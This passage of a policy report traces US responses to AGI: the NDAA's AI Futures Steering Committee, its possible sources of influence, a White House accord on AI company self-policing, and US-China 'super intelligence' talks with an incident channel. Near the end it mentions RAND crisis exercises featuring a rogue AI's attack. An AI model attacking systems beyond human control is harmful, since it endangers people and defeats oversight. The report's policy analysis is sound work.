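Congress responded to AGI in the defense act for 2026, but on a much smaller scale. On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon by April 1, 2026 (U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025)). Section 1535 of the defense act, which became law that December, requires an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by the same date. Rounds's bill is the likely source, given the shared deadline and similar name.

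DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee as a panel of top brass. According to Lawfare, its members are to forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress and plan for systems such as AGI. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* adds that they are to write policies for adopting such systems and reducing their risks. They must meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025)).

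Several organizations might have given Rounds the idea.

- Jim Mitre of RAND testified in March 2025 to the Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, which Rounds chairs, and advised officials to plan for AGI. Rounds introduced his bill four months later.
- SCSP's memo of January 2025 had asked for a steering committee on AGI, but at the White House, and to launch crash programs rather than study the subject.
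- In 2023 Rounds's office had an AI fellow whom Open Philanthropy paid for, but that was two years before the bill.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the committee among its successes in ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

RAND has the strongest claim to have influenced the committee, because the timing is close and the committee's work resembles what Mitre recommended. Rounds has not publicly confirmed this, and he was already interested enough in AI to hold a hearing on it.

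The committee softens the race framing slightly. Michael Kuiken of the USCC wanted to assume that China might be ahead, whereas Congress has told the Pentagon to investigate whether it is. The Pentagon's findings could still alarm people, particularly if the officers involved judge China more by its chips and models than by its plans.

### The accord and the talks with China

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and the government has no legal power to enforce it. Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

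Safety researchers had wanted outside checks on AI companies for years. The accord includes such checks, but the companies can abandon them. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord's name is not evidence that the researchers' ideas about superintelligence had reached the president.

The talks with China are closer to what the think tanks recommended. In September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios). The dialogue is about the risks and benefits of the technology, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

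Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details on November 10. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

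NSCAI recommended talks with rivals about AI and crises in 2021, and authors at RAND and CNAS had since done the same. But Trump and Xi were already meeting repeatedly in 2026 to discuss trade, and their governments may have added AI to the agenda simply because both were worried about it. Even at the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

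The incident channel would help with the problem in RAND's crisis exercises, where players could mistake a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one. Nobody has said publicly that any of the officials who negotiated the channel had taken part in such an exercise.
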